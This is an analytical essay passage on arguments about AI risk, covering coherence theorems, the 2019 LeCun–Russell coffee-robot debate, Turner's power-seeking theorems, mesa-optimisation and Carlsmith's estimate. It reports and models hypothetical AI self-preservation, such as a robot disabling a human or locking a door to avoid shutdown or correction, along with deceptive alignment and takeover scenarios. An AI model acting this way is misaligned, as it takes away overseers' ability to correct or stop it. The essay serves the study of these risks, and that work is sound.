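Ngo thought Grace had not addressed the main problem. She had moved from behaviour to internal preferences without saying what an internal preference is. In a footnote, she suggested that something might count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo thought Shah's objection still applied to this, because it describes behaviour. He said he did not know what it meant to claim that a real agent with weak goals has reason to become an expected utility maximiser, and he thought nobody else did either. He did not say the claim was false.

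He compared utility to health points in computer games. A character dies when its points reach zero, and mathematicians could prove theorems about why more points are always better. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage. But a surgeon who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about cells or digestion.

Another commenter liked the comparison but argued that it would be a great advance to prove that doctors should decide whom to treat first as if every patient had a number of health points, even if nobody could define "damage" exactly. Ngo agreed that such a number might help to set priorities, but thought it would mislead anyone trying to build a liver, and that people designing AI were in the same position as the liver-builder.

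I think that comparison identifies a real gap in Grace's argument.

Her gym assistant seems easy to understand because she stipulates its goals. With a real program, engineers would first have to find out whether anything inside it functions as a goal.

Shah's own reply to Grace was friendlier. He said that the argument from coherence works if an agent already cares about things and those things are fairly simple. He had meant only to deny that a machine must care about something just because it is intelligent. Grace then suggested separating the step from intelligence to weak goals from the step from weak goals to strong ones. Shah agreed that coherence might help with the second step, though neither knew how much. He also said that his objection should not, by itself, greatly change anyone's estimate of whether people will build goal-directed systems.

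Grace suggested that Shah replace "imply" in his title with "entail", since "imply" can mean "make likely" in ordinary speech, and the post's title now uses "entail". The first step remained open. Shah thought it questionable, at best, to describe the language model GPT-3 as caring about things, and researchers have since tried to measure how consistent such models' choices are. In 2022 Grace published a list of counterarguments to the wider case for AI risk.

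### Thornley and the missing axiom

Shah had accepted that advanced agents would look like expected utility maximisers and denied that this tells us much. The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the earlier claim. In a comment, Thornley set out the reasoning he was criticising. Theorems imply that an agent will be liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. Sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue dominated strategies, so we will be able to represent them as maximising expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he argued that no such theorems exist. He went through the results that people usually cite and compared them with the claim:

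| Result | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Agents whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility |
| Dutch book arguments | Agents whose probabilities break certain rules will accept bets that are sure to lose |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities |
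| Complete class theorem | Undominated policies maximise expected utility, if the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive |

The theorems in the first row do not mention losses. Dutch book arguments do, but they concern beliefs. For example, someone who gives heads a probability of 0.6 and tails 0.7 will value a promise of 0.8 apples however the coin lands at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, and will give up a whole apple for it. This is a good reason to have probabilities that add up to 1, but it doesn't limit what someone may want. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky had called the real argument, comes closest to the claim but assumes completeness.

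#### Gaps in preference

Thornley argued that completeness is a substantial assumption, even though an agent that has to choose will choose something. There are two ways to have no preference between a pair of options, and completeness allows only indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if a dollar is added to it. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still have none if the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley called this a preferential gap.

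Philosophers have proposed a money-pump argument against such gaps. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but it has a gap between B and each of them.

The agent starts with A, which is the egg and a dollar. It has no objection to swapping A for B, or B for A−, which is the egg without the dollar. If it makes both trades, it ends up with only the egg, although it could have kept both.

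The agent with circular preferences paid at every step because it preferred what it was getting. Here the agent's preferences permit it to trade but never require it to. Thornley proposed a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than something the agent has already turned down. After swapping A for B, the agent remembers that it gave up A. Since A− is worse than A, it refuses the next trade and keeps the album, which avoids the loss without filling either gap.

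Thornley argued that this policy blocks every money pump for completeness, and that following it never forces the agent to act against its preferences. His proof assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can predict its own later choices. Such an agent enters a series of trades only if at least one possible result is no worse than what it gives up, so it always has an acceptable option left. An agent that cannot see ahead might swap A for B and then have to give up B for one of two things, both worse than A. Thornley would blame that loss on the agent's ignorance. This is a fair defence of the agent's preferences, but real machines will often lack this foresight.

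The policy also fits a suggestion in the comments on Grace's post that an agent might find an easy way to avoid a loss without changing its preferences. If an agent can protect itself by remembering what it has turned down, the risk of losing from this kind of trade gives it little reason to make its preferences complete.

#### Objections to Thornley

Much of the criticism of *There are no coherence theorems* concerned its title. One commenter said that one could equally deny that there are impossibility theorems about voting, because those also depend on assumptions that may be false in practice. Shah pointed out that every theorem has assumptions, and he proved a small theorem of his own. Suppose an agent puts a price on moving from any possible world to any other, and nobody can profit by taking it through a series of moves that ends where it began. Then if the agent would pay to go from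 the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, it would have to be paid to go from the third back to the first.

Thornley accepted the proof, but it rules out only circular preferences. It does not show that the agent maximises expected utility, and it assumes completeness because the agent has a price for every move. Shah then agreed that no coherence theorems exist under Thornley's definition, which he found odd. They also agreed that adding complete and transitive preferences to the assumptions gives a correct theorem. The critics' complaint about the title was therefore reasonable, but the claim Thornley attacked does omit an important assumption.

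Shah also thought he had made the same objection in 2018, when he wrote that nothing forces an agent to have preferences at all. Thornley replied that nobody had pointed out that the cited theorems did not support the claim. The two objections are close but seem to conflict, because Shah holds that every agent maximises some utility function, while Thornley holds that an agent with gaps maximises none.

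The conflict disappears once we specify whether the utility function is defined over items or over whole histories. Suppose an agent that follows Thornley's policy has the album. If it gave up the egg and the dollar to get the album, it will refuse to swap the album for the egg alone, but if it has owned the album all along, it may accept. No utility function that depends only on which item the agent ends up with can explain both choices. A function over whole histories can, because the two histories differ, but some function of this kind can be found to fit any behaviour.

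A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, restated the disputed claim in terms of strategies in a game. It tried to prove the claim false in general, then considered which narrower versions might be worth pursuing.

### From coherence to danger

Thornley's argument removes a reason to expect AI systems to be utility maximisers, but it doesn't show that agents with incomplete preferences are safe. An agent that can't rank eggs against albums may still prefer two eggs to one and two albums to one, which would give it a reason to acquire money, since money buys both. An agent can therefore be dangerous even if it lacks the complete preferences that the theorem requires.

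A defender who wants to predict dangerous behaviour needs other assumptions, in addition to high capability:

1. The machine has preferences about what happens in the world, beyond its own next action.
2. These preferences are consistent enough for its efforts to add up over time.
3. More resources, and staying switched on, would help it get what it prefers.
4. It puts little or no value on what people would lose if it took those resources.

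Coherence arguments mostly support the second assumption. If a machine already has goals, its makers and competitors will tend to punish waste, and so will the machine itself if it can notice the waste. But AI Impacts warned that this pressure might often be too weak to matter.

The third assumption excludes the twitching robot, because extra resources would not help it twitch more correctly. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had made this assumption explicit in a formal model of Omohundro's drives. In their model, an agent strips a region of its resources if it does not care what happens there and those resources let it achieve strictly more elsewhere. This is the premise about shared resources that Russell had left unstated in 2014, and it does not follow from any of the axioms.

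Most of the disagreement concerned the first assumption. One reviewer of Shah's post argued that powerful machines with goals seem necessary, or at least very desirable, for defending against other dangerous AIs, because such a defence would take elaborate long-term plans. That would be a reason to build such machines, but it does not show that every capable machine will have goals. A later reply to Shah argued that if a training process grades a system by its results, it will give low marks to strategies that go round in circles and waste energy, and so will remove strange preferences for particular histories. This is a better argument than the one from the theorem because it refers to something engineers do, though its conclusion depends on what they grade.

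Developers could also grade a system's actions rather than their outcomes. One critic of the utility-maximiser argument imagined a trading program that copies the decisions of a profit-maximising trader whenever they are legal and makes no trade when they are not. The program maximises a utility function over its own actions, and it could be about as profitable as any trader who obeys the law. That function would give it no reason to buy more computers or to stop people from switching it off. The critic admitted that profits are much easier to measure than legality, so developers would be tempted to train on profits alone.

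## The dispute over the coffee-fetching robot, from 2019

The argument about coherence took place mostly among safety researchers, but in September 2019 some of the best-known people in machine learning publicly debated a related question. Yann LeCun of Facebook and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just published a short article in *Scientific American*, "Don't Fear the Terminator". They argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Evolution gave some animals that drive, they wrote, but AI never had to evolve. LeCun linked to the article on Facebook, and Stuart Russell joined the discussion in the comments, as did Yoshua Bengio, who had recently shared the Turing Award with LeCun. A LessWrong post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, preserves the exchange.

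One commenter raised Omohundro's point about self-preservation, using the example of an AI told to make money on the stock market. Russell offered a smaller example, a Markov decision process, which is a mathematical model of an agent whose actions move it between states and earn it rewards. His robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some probability, "however small", that a human will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the best plan for fetching coffee must include pressing the button, even though nobody gave the robot any hatred or desire for power. He called this a simple mathematical observation.

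### When the button is worth pressing

Russell gave no numbers, but they are easy to supply. Let the coffee be worth 1 if it arrives at the usual time. While the robot is on its way, someone switches it off with probability p, and then no coffee arrives. A robot that sets off at once can therefore expect 1 − p. Pressing the button first removes the risk but takes one extra step, and the delay multiplies the coffee's value by d, a number no greater than 1. Pressing is the better plan only if

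d > 1 − p

With d = 0.999, the results for three levels of risk are:

| Risk p | Set off at once | Press the button first | Press first, with a penalty of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.989 |

The robot presses the button when the risk is 1 in 100 but ignores the human when it is 1 in 10,000, because the penalty for delay then outweighs the risk. Russell's "however small" is therefore true only if there is no such penalty. He had not mentioned one, so his conclusion holds for the model as he described it, but it fails if delay carries even a slight penalty.

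Impatience is less of a safeguard in long tasks, because the risk of being switched off accumulates while pressing the button still takes only one step. If the robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being switched off at every step of a 100-step trip, its total risk is about 1 in 100, and pressing the button is again the better choice. People would presumably want a very capable machine for projects much longer than fetching coffee.

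Zador asked who had decided that switching off the human was optimal. He said a robot that attacks people risks retaliation, so killing them would hardly ever be its best plan. Russell answered that switching off the human was optimal in the model he had defined, and compared Zador's objection to denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Zador replied that the killer robot was more like solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but not a natural or likely solution.

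The model can include Zador's point about retaliation. Suppose the attack fails with probability q, and the robot then delivers nothing. Pressing is now worth d(1 − q), and at p = 0.01 it is the better choice only if q is below about 0.009. The robot has to be more than 99 per cent sure of winning before it attacks to remove a 1 per cent risk. This is a good reason not to expect attacks from weak robots, but it is less reassuring about the machine in the utility-maximiser argument, which by assumption can succeed against human opposition.

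LeCun also said that the robot's interest in self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee, which is correct for a single cup but not for a standing order. He thought that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones, and gave the example of orangutans, which are intelligent but do not try to dominate each other. In the model, the incentive to disable the human is weak. At p = 0.01, doing so gains the robot 0.009 of a cup of coffee, which almost any competing concern would outweigh. But Russell's robot has no competing concerns, so as a maximiser it would disable the human even for that small a gain.

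### Adding terms to the objective

LeCun mainly replied that designers would supply those concerns. He thought Russell's example would matter only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines were stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He said that a car without brakes would also kill people, but that nobody builds cars that way.

This works for the button. At p = 0.01, any penalty above 0.009 for pressing the button makes the robot set off at once. At p = 0.1, the penalty has to be above 0.099. The robot can never gain more than one cup of coffee by pressing the button, so a penalty of 1 is enough whatever the value of p.

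But a robot that is not allowed to press the button could lock the kitchen door instead. If locking the door also takes one step, it is worth 0.999 and carries no penalty. Zador had mentioned that a very powerful robot could do something similar, putting a force field around the off switch, without killing anyone. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things safety researchers are trying to avoid.

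The designers could penalise locking the door as well, and each further trick as they thought of it. They could try to cover every case by penalising anything that makes a switch-off less likely, but this would also penalise making good coffee, because people rarely switch off a robot they are pleased with. The designers would have to define which ways of staying switched on are acceptable, which is much harder than putting a penalty on a button.

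Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, asked why anyone would build a coffee robot able to kill people without teaching it that coffee is not worth a life. She accepted that this was still a research problem, but was more optimistic than Russell about solving it. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute replied that there are too many such caveats to write them all into an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

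LeCun thought he and Russell might agree that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He thought they might also agree that people should be able to adjust an objective by interacting with the machine, much as they do when raising children. He said that Facebook, for example, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since also dropped time spent in the app as a criterion.

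Russell thought this example proved his point. Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, although LeCun had said that only someone extremely stupid would do that with a powerful machine. Both men described the case correctly. Facebook chose a bad objective, and it was able to replace it later because the system had no way to stop its engineers.

That matters because the coffee robot, like Omohundro's chess robot, has a reason to resist a new objective. If people change its objective to fetching tea, no coffee arrives, so the same inequality holds when p is the probability that somebody corrects the robot. LeCun's remedy works only if the robot is too weak to prevent the correction or its designers have already given it an objective under which it tolerates correction.

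LeCun's other safeguards relied mostly on the machine being weak. He said that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as people are vulnerable to viruses. A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because "specialized machines always beat general ones". Russell found this idea terrifying. LeCun compared the defenders to police with jurisdiction only over AI systems, and suggested that equally powerful AI could also set the objectives of other AI. Bengio objected, from experience with machine learning, that a network trained to judge another tends to be biased, and that a system goes wrong when it optimises against a fixed judge.

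Bengio also summarised the debate, which he thought came down to whether people could handle the gap between a machine's objective and their own values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were perhaps satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving this problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to humanity's existence. Bengio himself thought a solution was plausible but uncertain. He worried that more powerful systems would be better at exploiting any gap, and that their mistakes would do more harm and leave less time to react. He also feared that a greedy or careless person might release a dangerous system even if others knew how to build a safe one.

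Towards the end, LeCun denied that there was a high risk of creating an existential threat by accident, and said that such threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell gave climate change as a counterexample, since nobody designed it. He compared fossil-fuel companies to machines that maximise a fixed objective, profit, and damage whatever the objective leaves out. LeCun thought such problems belonged to law and economics more than to AI. He added that until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous intelligent machine, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels". He was still sceptical in February 2026. *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Panda, 2026) reports that LeCun, as executive chairman of AMI Labs, said at a summit in India that the obsession with artificial general intelligence was overhyped.

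*Fetch The Coffee!*, a LessWrong essay from October 2019, made a better case for LeCun's position than he had. It distinguishes two robots. The first is a kind of Roomba with a cup holder, programmed only to carry coffee. It might spill coffee on someone, but it could not plan to kill them. The second can carry out almost any spoken request, so it has to work out whose coffee is meant, how much to bring, and that a downloaded picture of a cup will not do. If it can infer all this from general principles, it would be strange for the same principles to lead it to conclude that killing someone on the way is acceptable, so some safeguards might develop as part of general competence.

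Commenters replied, as others had to Loosemore, that a machine can understand a request without caring about it. One described a machine that maximises the number of requests it satisfies. It fetches coffee perfectly, but also breeds a new race of beings who constantly make requests that are easy to satisfy. This could happen if the machine maximises such a count, but the thought experiment cannot show whether training a machine to be helpful would produce such a maximiser.

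### A definition with boundaries

The year after the Facebook debate, three researchers from Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, tried to state the problem in the language of machine learning. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, began with LeCun's kind of remedy in its most general form. Suppose a verifier R′ gives a sequence of events the value 1 if it is acceptable to people and 0 if it is catastrophic. The designers can then replace almost any reward R with

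R + c(R′ − 1)

where c is a very large number. Acceptable sequences keep their old reward, and catastrophic ones lose c. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues called this solution trivial, and said the real problem is that nobody knows how to write R′ as an efficient program. Russell could have said the same to LeCun.

However, they rejected the way safety researchers defined the problem. On the usual account, as they understood it, a system is misaligned if optimising its reward leads to a catastrophe. If self-driving cars worked exactly as intended, but professional drivers lost their jobs and social unrest followed, the cars would count as misaligned. By the same reasoning, so would combustion engines and cattle farming, which both contribute to climate change. They argued that a theory that condemns all technology is useless, because "a theory that cannot place boundaries to its domain is inevitably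 vacuous".

They therefore separated "strategic" misalignment, where a system changes the world during training to raise its reward, from "agnostic" misalignment, where the harm comes later as an unplanned side effect. To make this precise, they imagined a system that learns in a buffered environment, such as a simulator or a fixed collection of data. The system counts as non-strategic if what it has learned leads to acceptable sequences inside that environment with at least some chosen probability. They classed any harm it causes outside that environment as a butterfly effect or malicious use, and regarded neither as a problem specific to AI.

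They then proved that learning from a fixed collection of data is always non-strategic. For example, when a program learns to label photographs, its labels don't change the photographs, so it cannot change its world to improve its score. They therefore concluded that most machine learning in use in 2020 was safe from strategic misalignment.

The proof is correct, but it establishes less than the word "safe" suggests. The verifier checks only the photographs and their true labels, not the program's answers, so any program would pass, including one that labels every tumour harmless. The result also does little to weaken the utility-maximiser argument, whose premises concern systems that plan and act in the world and so never applied to photo labelling.

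Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues were nearly as worried as Russell about systems of that kind, which learn by reinforcement. They described a hypothetical fleet of self-driving cars with a sensible-looking reward for avoiding accidents, keeping to the legal speed and driving smoothly. All the cars stop, and when the passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and drive off at exactly the legal speed, with nobody inside to interfere. The designers had forgotten to reward carrying people. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought that existing technology could produce failures like this, and judged reinforcement learning in the real world to be categorically unsafe.

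They allowed reinforcement learning in a simulator if a person can watch the results and tell whether they are acceptable. They calculated that the person must see about 300 runs without a bad one to be 95 per cent sure that fewer than 1 run in 100 is bad.

Their definition works well for the coffee robot if the simulator includes the human and the button. At p = 0.01 the robot presses the button on every trip, and the reviewer will reject it after the first. But if the robot benefits from pressing the button only in an unusual situation that arises once in 1,000 trips, the reviewer has about a 74 per cent chance of not seeing that situation in 300 runs. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only a limit of 1 in 100. But a million robots making one trip a day would meet that situation about 1,000 times daily.

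The definition works badly if the simulator leaves the human out. The robot then learns to fetch coffee in an empty building, passes every test, and counts as non-strategic. That is reasonable if the robot only repeats the movements it has learned, because it has never learned to stop anyone. But a robot that keeps planning in the real building could discover what the off switch does and prevent people from using it. The definition would class this as a butterfly effect, although it is the behaviour Russell described.

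Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised a related weakness and named it after the film *The Matrix*. A chatbot rewarded for making people happy might find that less intelligent people are happier, and gradually lower its users' intelligence. If the simulator does not record intelligence, a reviewer will see only contented people. They left open when human reviewers can be trusted.

### What "most reward functions" means

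In a comment under *Fetch The Coffee!*, a reader compared LeCun to someone who has seen a proof that typing random characters into a certain computer will probably make it explode. The person answers that nobody would be stupid enough to do that and sits down to write his next paper, whereas a wiser person would first find out what causes the explosions. The comparison is fair only if dangerous objectives are common, and in 2019 nobody had proved that they were.

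Alexander Turner, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, had spent that summer looking for such a proof and was frustrated that he did not have one when the debate began. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) later provided one, and the final version appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2021. Rohin Shah, who had come up with the twitching robot example, was a co-author.

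A simplified case shows how the proof works. A robot in a corridor can end up in one of three permanent states: in the kitchen, in the office, or switched off. Any three different rewards, such as 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to these states in six ways. In two of them, being switched off has the highest reward, so the robot does best to let people switch it off. In the other four, it does best to avoid being switched off.

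The proof pairs up reward functions by swapping the rewards of two states. If a reward function makes being switched off the best outcome, swapping the rewards of that state and the kitchen makes the kitchen best. Every function that makes shutdown best therefore has a partner that makes staying on best. Turner and colleagues compared this to a vote among all the rearrangements of a reward function, and shutdown can never win that vote. They wrote that "most" reward functions favour something if it wins or ties this vote, whichever reward function supplies the rewards.

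They also defined power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Let V be the most reward that a robot can collect from a state s onwards, with future rewards discounted by d per step as before, and let R be the reward for being in s itself. Then

POWER(s) = ((1 − d)/d) × average of (V − R)

where the average covers the reward functions that the robot might have. Subtracting R removes the reward for where the robot already is, and the fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as d approaches 1. If the reward of each place is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot that is switched off has a power of 1/2, because it gets one random reward for ever and the average is 1/2. A robot that can choose between two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

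The theorems rest on several assumptions about the environment and the robot:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the robot can observe which one it is in.
- The robot follows an optimal policy, meaning that no other way of choosing its actions would earn more reward.
- Being switched off is a single state that the robot can never leave, while staying on gives access to several other states where it could remain.
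- For the main result about shutdown, the robot maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so delay costs nothing.

The last of these is the assumption Russell needed for "however small". Turner and colleagues also proved results for impatient robots, but these results require symmetries in the environment that are harder to find.

They illustrated the result about shutdown with the video game Pac-Man. If we keep the rules of movement but replace the score with some other reward, the player usually does better by not dying at once, because death leads to a single final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, strengthened the bound. In the small example environment from the earlier paper, they showed that at least three-quarters of the rearrangements of any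 reward function favour avoiding shutdown; the earlier proof had guaranteed only half. They suggested that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

Optimal policies do not always seek power, even on this definition. Turner and colleagues gave an example in which one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the second route is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. Similarly, a large railway station offers more destinations, but going there may be a detour for most journeys.

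The most important limitation is that every rearrangement of the reward counts equally. One rearrangement rewards the coffee robot for being switched off instead of for delivering coffee, which no customer would want. Others reward it for standing in a particular corner. Counting all possible objectives therefore does not answer LeCun's point that people choose objectives with care. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also said that their results did not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power, and they suggested only as a conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

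Thorstad (2026), a philosopher, pressed both points in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. A robot that avoids shutdown may do so to help people or save whales, so the theorems do not show that it would take control from humanity. He also doubted that we can learn anything about the values an agent is likely to have by rearranging its values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and might score helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the scores would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of outcomes multiplies the rearrangements that would make him a criminal, but does not make him any more dangerous.

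One of Thorstad's examples replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the robot counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland has ten states where the robot can stay, and the only alternatives are the kitchen and the office, then 10 out of 12 ways of assigning different rewards to these states put the highest reward in Dreamland. By the same reasoning that led to the conclusion that most robots would avoid shutdown, most would now choose to enter Dreamland for ever. If this is right, the danger has an easy solution. But if a sensible robot would treat Dreamland much like being switched off, counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

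A defender could reply that most reward functions favour Dreamland only because it has more states than the world outside. A robot that stays awake can also count sheep, and if the outside world contains everything that Dreamland does, most reward functions favour staying awake instead. This reply defends the theorem as a claim about options, but it doesn't show that developers are likely to choose or train a reward function that favours staying on.

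### From optimal policies to trained systems

Turner was at first more confident than his theorems justified. When he reviewed the Facebook debate for LessWrong, he called it "really, really confused", though he often agreed with Russell and Bengio. He thought the participants should have fixed an environment and a set of beliefs about the AI's objective, and then argued about how likely seeking power was to be optimal. He credited LeCun and Zador with one good question: why would an objective that people choose have to reward seeking power?

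Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), answered the complaint that no designer would be foolish enough to give an AI a narrow objective. He predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI reason to take over the world, and he put the chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70 per cent. But "most possible objectives" was again a count of rearrangements, and the dispute was about which objectives designers would choose.

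Turner then changed his mind for a different reason. In May 2023 he added a warning to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post about the theorems, saying he now considered it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that it gave a "cripplingly unrealistic" picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

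He objected that reward is part of a training procedure and need not become the trained system's goal. In many learning methods, the reward determines how strongly the procedure reinforces whatever the program has just done. Suppose the coffee robot never tries the button during training. Pressing it is then never reinforced, even though the optimal policy includes it. If the robot sometimes presses the button by chance, the advantage is 0.999 against 0.99, and it would need several hundred ordinary trips to distinguish that difference from luck. A robot trained this way may fetch coffee very reliably and never learn to disable anyone.

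Turner rejected some of his earlier work but had a higher opinion of his 2022 paper with Tadepalli, which drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It requires only that decision-making be "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing some setting, such as the reward used in training, can redirect the agent from one outcome to another. Turner and Tadepalli proved that if more outcomes require power than not, most settings lead to outcomes that require it. Their theorem is closer to how engineers build AI, but it still counts settings without accounting for which ones engineers are likely to use.

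In 2024 Turner extended his criticism to other people's work, writing in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that the field of AI alignment is partly founded on "fundamentally confused ideas". He worried that people were basing policy proposals on these ideas. He saw no good argument that future language models would threaten humanity without anyone directing them towards a large task, but he remained concerned that people would turn such models into agents and give them large projects.

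One reader objected that some learning systems do move towards maximising reward, such as DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and improves its behaviour by predicting what would happen in it. This limits Turner's argument, because a robot that can predict the effect of the button does not need to have pressed it hundreds of times to discover that pressing it brings more coffee.

In 2019, LeCun said something close to Turner's later view. He told Russell that existing AI systems are trained in advance to optimise an objective and then carry out their task "with no regards to the objective", so they have no way to deviate from what they learned. But he expected future autonomous machines to be driven by an objective, part of which their handlers could train. If such a machine searches for the plan that scores highest on its objective, Russell's argument applies to it despite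 Turner's criticism, and its safety depends on what its handlers have trained it to value by the time it can stop them from training it further.

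## Restating the argument without a utility maximiser, from 2019

By 2019, some people who worked on AI safety had stopped defending the idea that advanced AI would maximise one fixed function. They still thought it might be dangerous, but they wanted reasons that applied to the systems that engineers were building. Two of the most thorough critics, Eric Drexler and Ben Garfinkel, worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

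Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, published *Reframing Superintelligence* in January 2019. He objected to the assumption that very capable AI would be a single agent with plans of its own. The industry was producing systems that each do one kind of job, such as translating a text or designing a part, which he called services. A service has limited time and computing power and stops when it has delivered its result. Drexler argued that a large collection of services could do whatever people want from a superintelligence, including developing new services, even if none of them had a long-term goal.

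In a clip factory of this kind, one service might forecast demand while another designs a machine. The design service gains nothing by preventing people from switching it off, because its job ends when the drawing is done. But somebody has to combine the services. If the owner asks one more system to direct all the others to raise profits over the next ten years, the factory as a whole may plan like a single agent, even though most of its parts do not. Drexler gave good reasons to think that people could do without such a system, but whether they will depends on what customers want to buy.

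In a 2020 interview, Garfinkel criticised the classic texts for using loosely defined concepts, such as intelligence and goals, and for relying on toy examples like the paperclip factory. A toy example can show that a disaster is conceivable, but it gives little evidence of how likely the disaster is when people build a system gradually and test it as they go. Ten years earlier, Goertzel had asked for an argument about likelihood.

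### Goals that training produces

In the classic accounts, a programmer usually wrote the dangerous goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considered how a system might acquire a goal that nobody wrote. In machine learning, programmers choose a measure of success, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network scores well. The programmers do not choose how the network achieves its score.

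Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it does not search for anything. Shah's recipe can fit a utility function to the cap's behaviour, but the cap still does not qualify, because the definition depends on how a system works internally.

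The training algorithm is an optimiser in this sense, and the network it produces may be one too, if it has learned to compare plans before it acts. Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a mesa-optimiser. Its objective can differ from the one the programmers used in training. Purely as an illustration, they compared this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but gave them brains that plan for other things, so some people decide not to have children.

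In their example of how the two objectives can differ, an agent learns to find the door in training mazes where every door happens to be red. Suppose it trains on 1,000 mazes and earns one point for each door it reaches. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things would both score 1,000, so training does not favour either. In a maze with a blue door and a red chair, however, the agent that seeks red things will navigate skilfully to the chair. Putting a blue door and a red chair in just 50 of the training mazes would have lowered that agent's score by 50 points, but the programmers would have had to think of varying the colour.

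This answers LeCun, who said that only foolish designers would give a powerful machine a bad objective. The designers of the maze chose the right objective, but the agent may still learn a different one. Hubinger and colleagues used "outer alignment" for matching the training objective to what people want, and "inner alignment" for matching the network's own objective to the training objective. The boat that circled a lagoon for points is a failure of outer alignment, and the agent that runs to the red chair is a failure of inner alignment.

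Hubinger and colleagues also described deceptive alignment, in which a network understands the training objective and scores well on it only as a means to some other goal. This describes how Bostrom's treacherous turn could arise from training. Deceptive alignment also requires a lot of the network, which must have a goal that extends beyond training and know enough about its situation to protect that goal.

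The paper keeps much of the old argument, since a mesa-optimiser still has an explicit objective and may take extreme actions to maximise it. The paper changes the source of the objective, and therefore the reason to expect the objective to be wrong. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions under which training produces a mesa-optimiser were very poorly understood. They added in a footnote that they were assuming that internal search leads to coherent objectives, and that it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for this.

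Richard Ngo, who had criticised the coherence arguments for their undefined terms, based his own case for AI risk on how deep learning works. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that if developers train future systems much as they train the best current ones, those systems could learn to deceive people because deception earns higher reward. They could also acquire goals that carry over to situations outside training, and seek power to achieve them. The argument relies on claims about what training tends to produce, which researchers can test on smaller systems, and not on a theorem about rational choice.

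### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the most complete restatement. He wrote it as a report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. He wanted to respond to the objections of Shah, Drexler, Garfinkel, LeCun and others, and he avoided "models of 'utility function maximization' and related concepts". He divided the case into six claims about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

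| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a bearable cost, AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Building it so that it never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder than building a flawed version that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and together do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
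| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the total to about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent.

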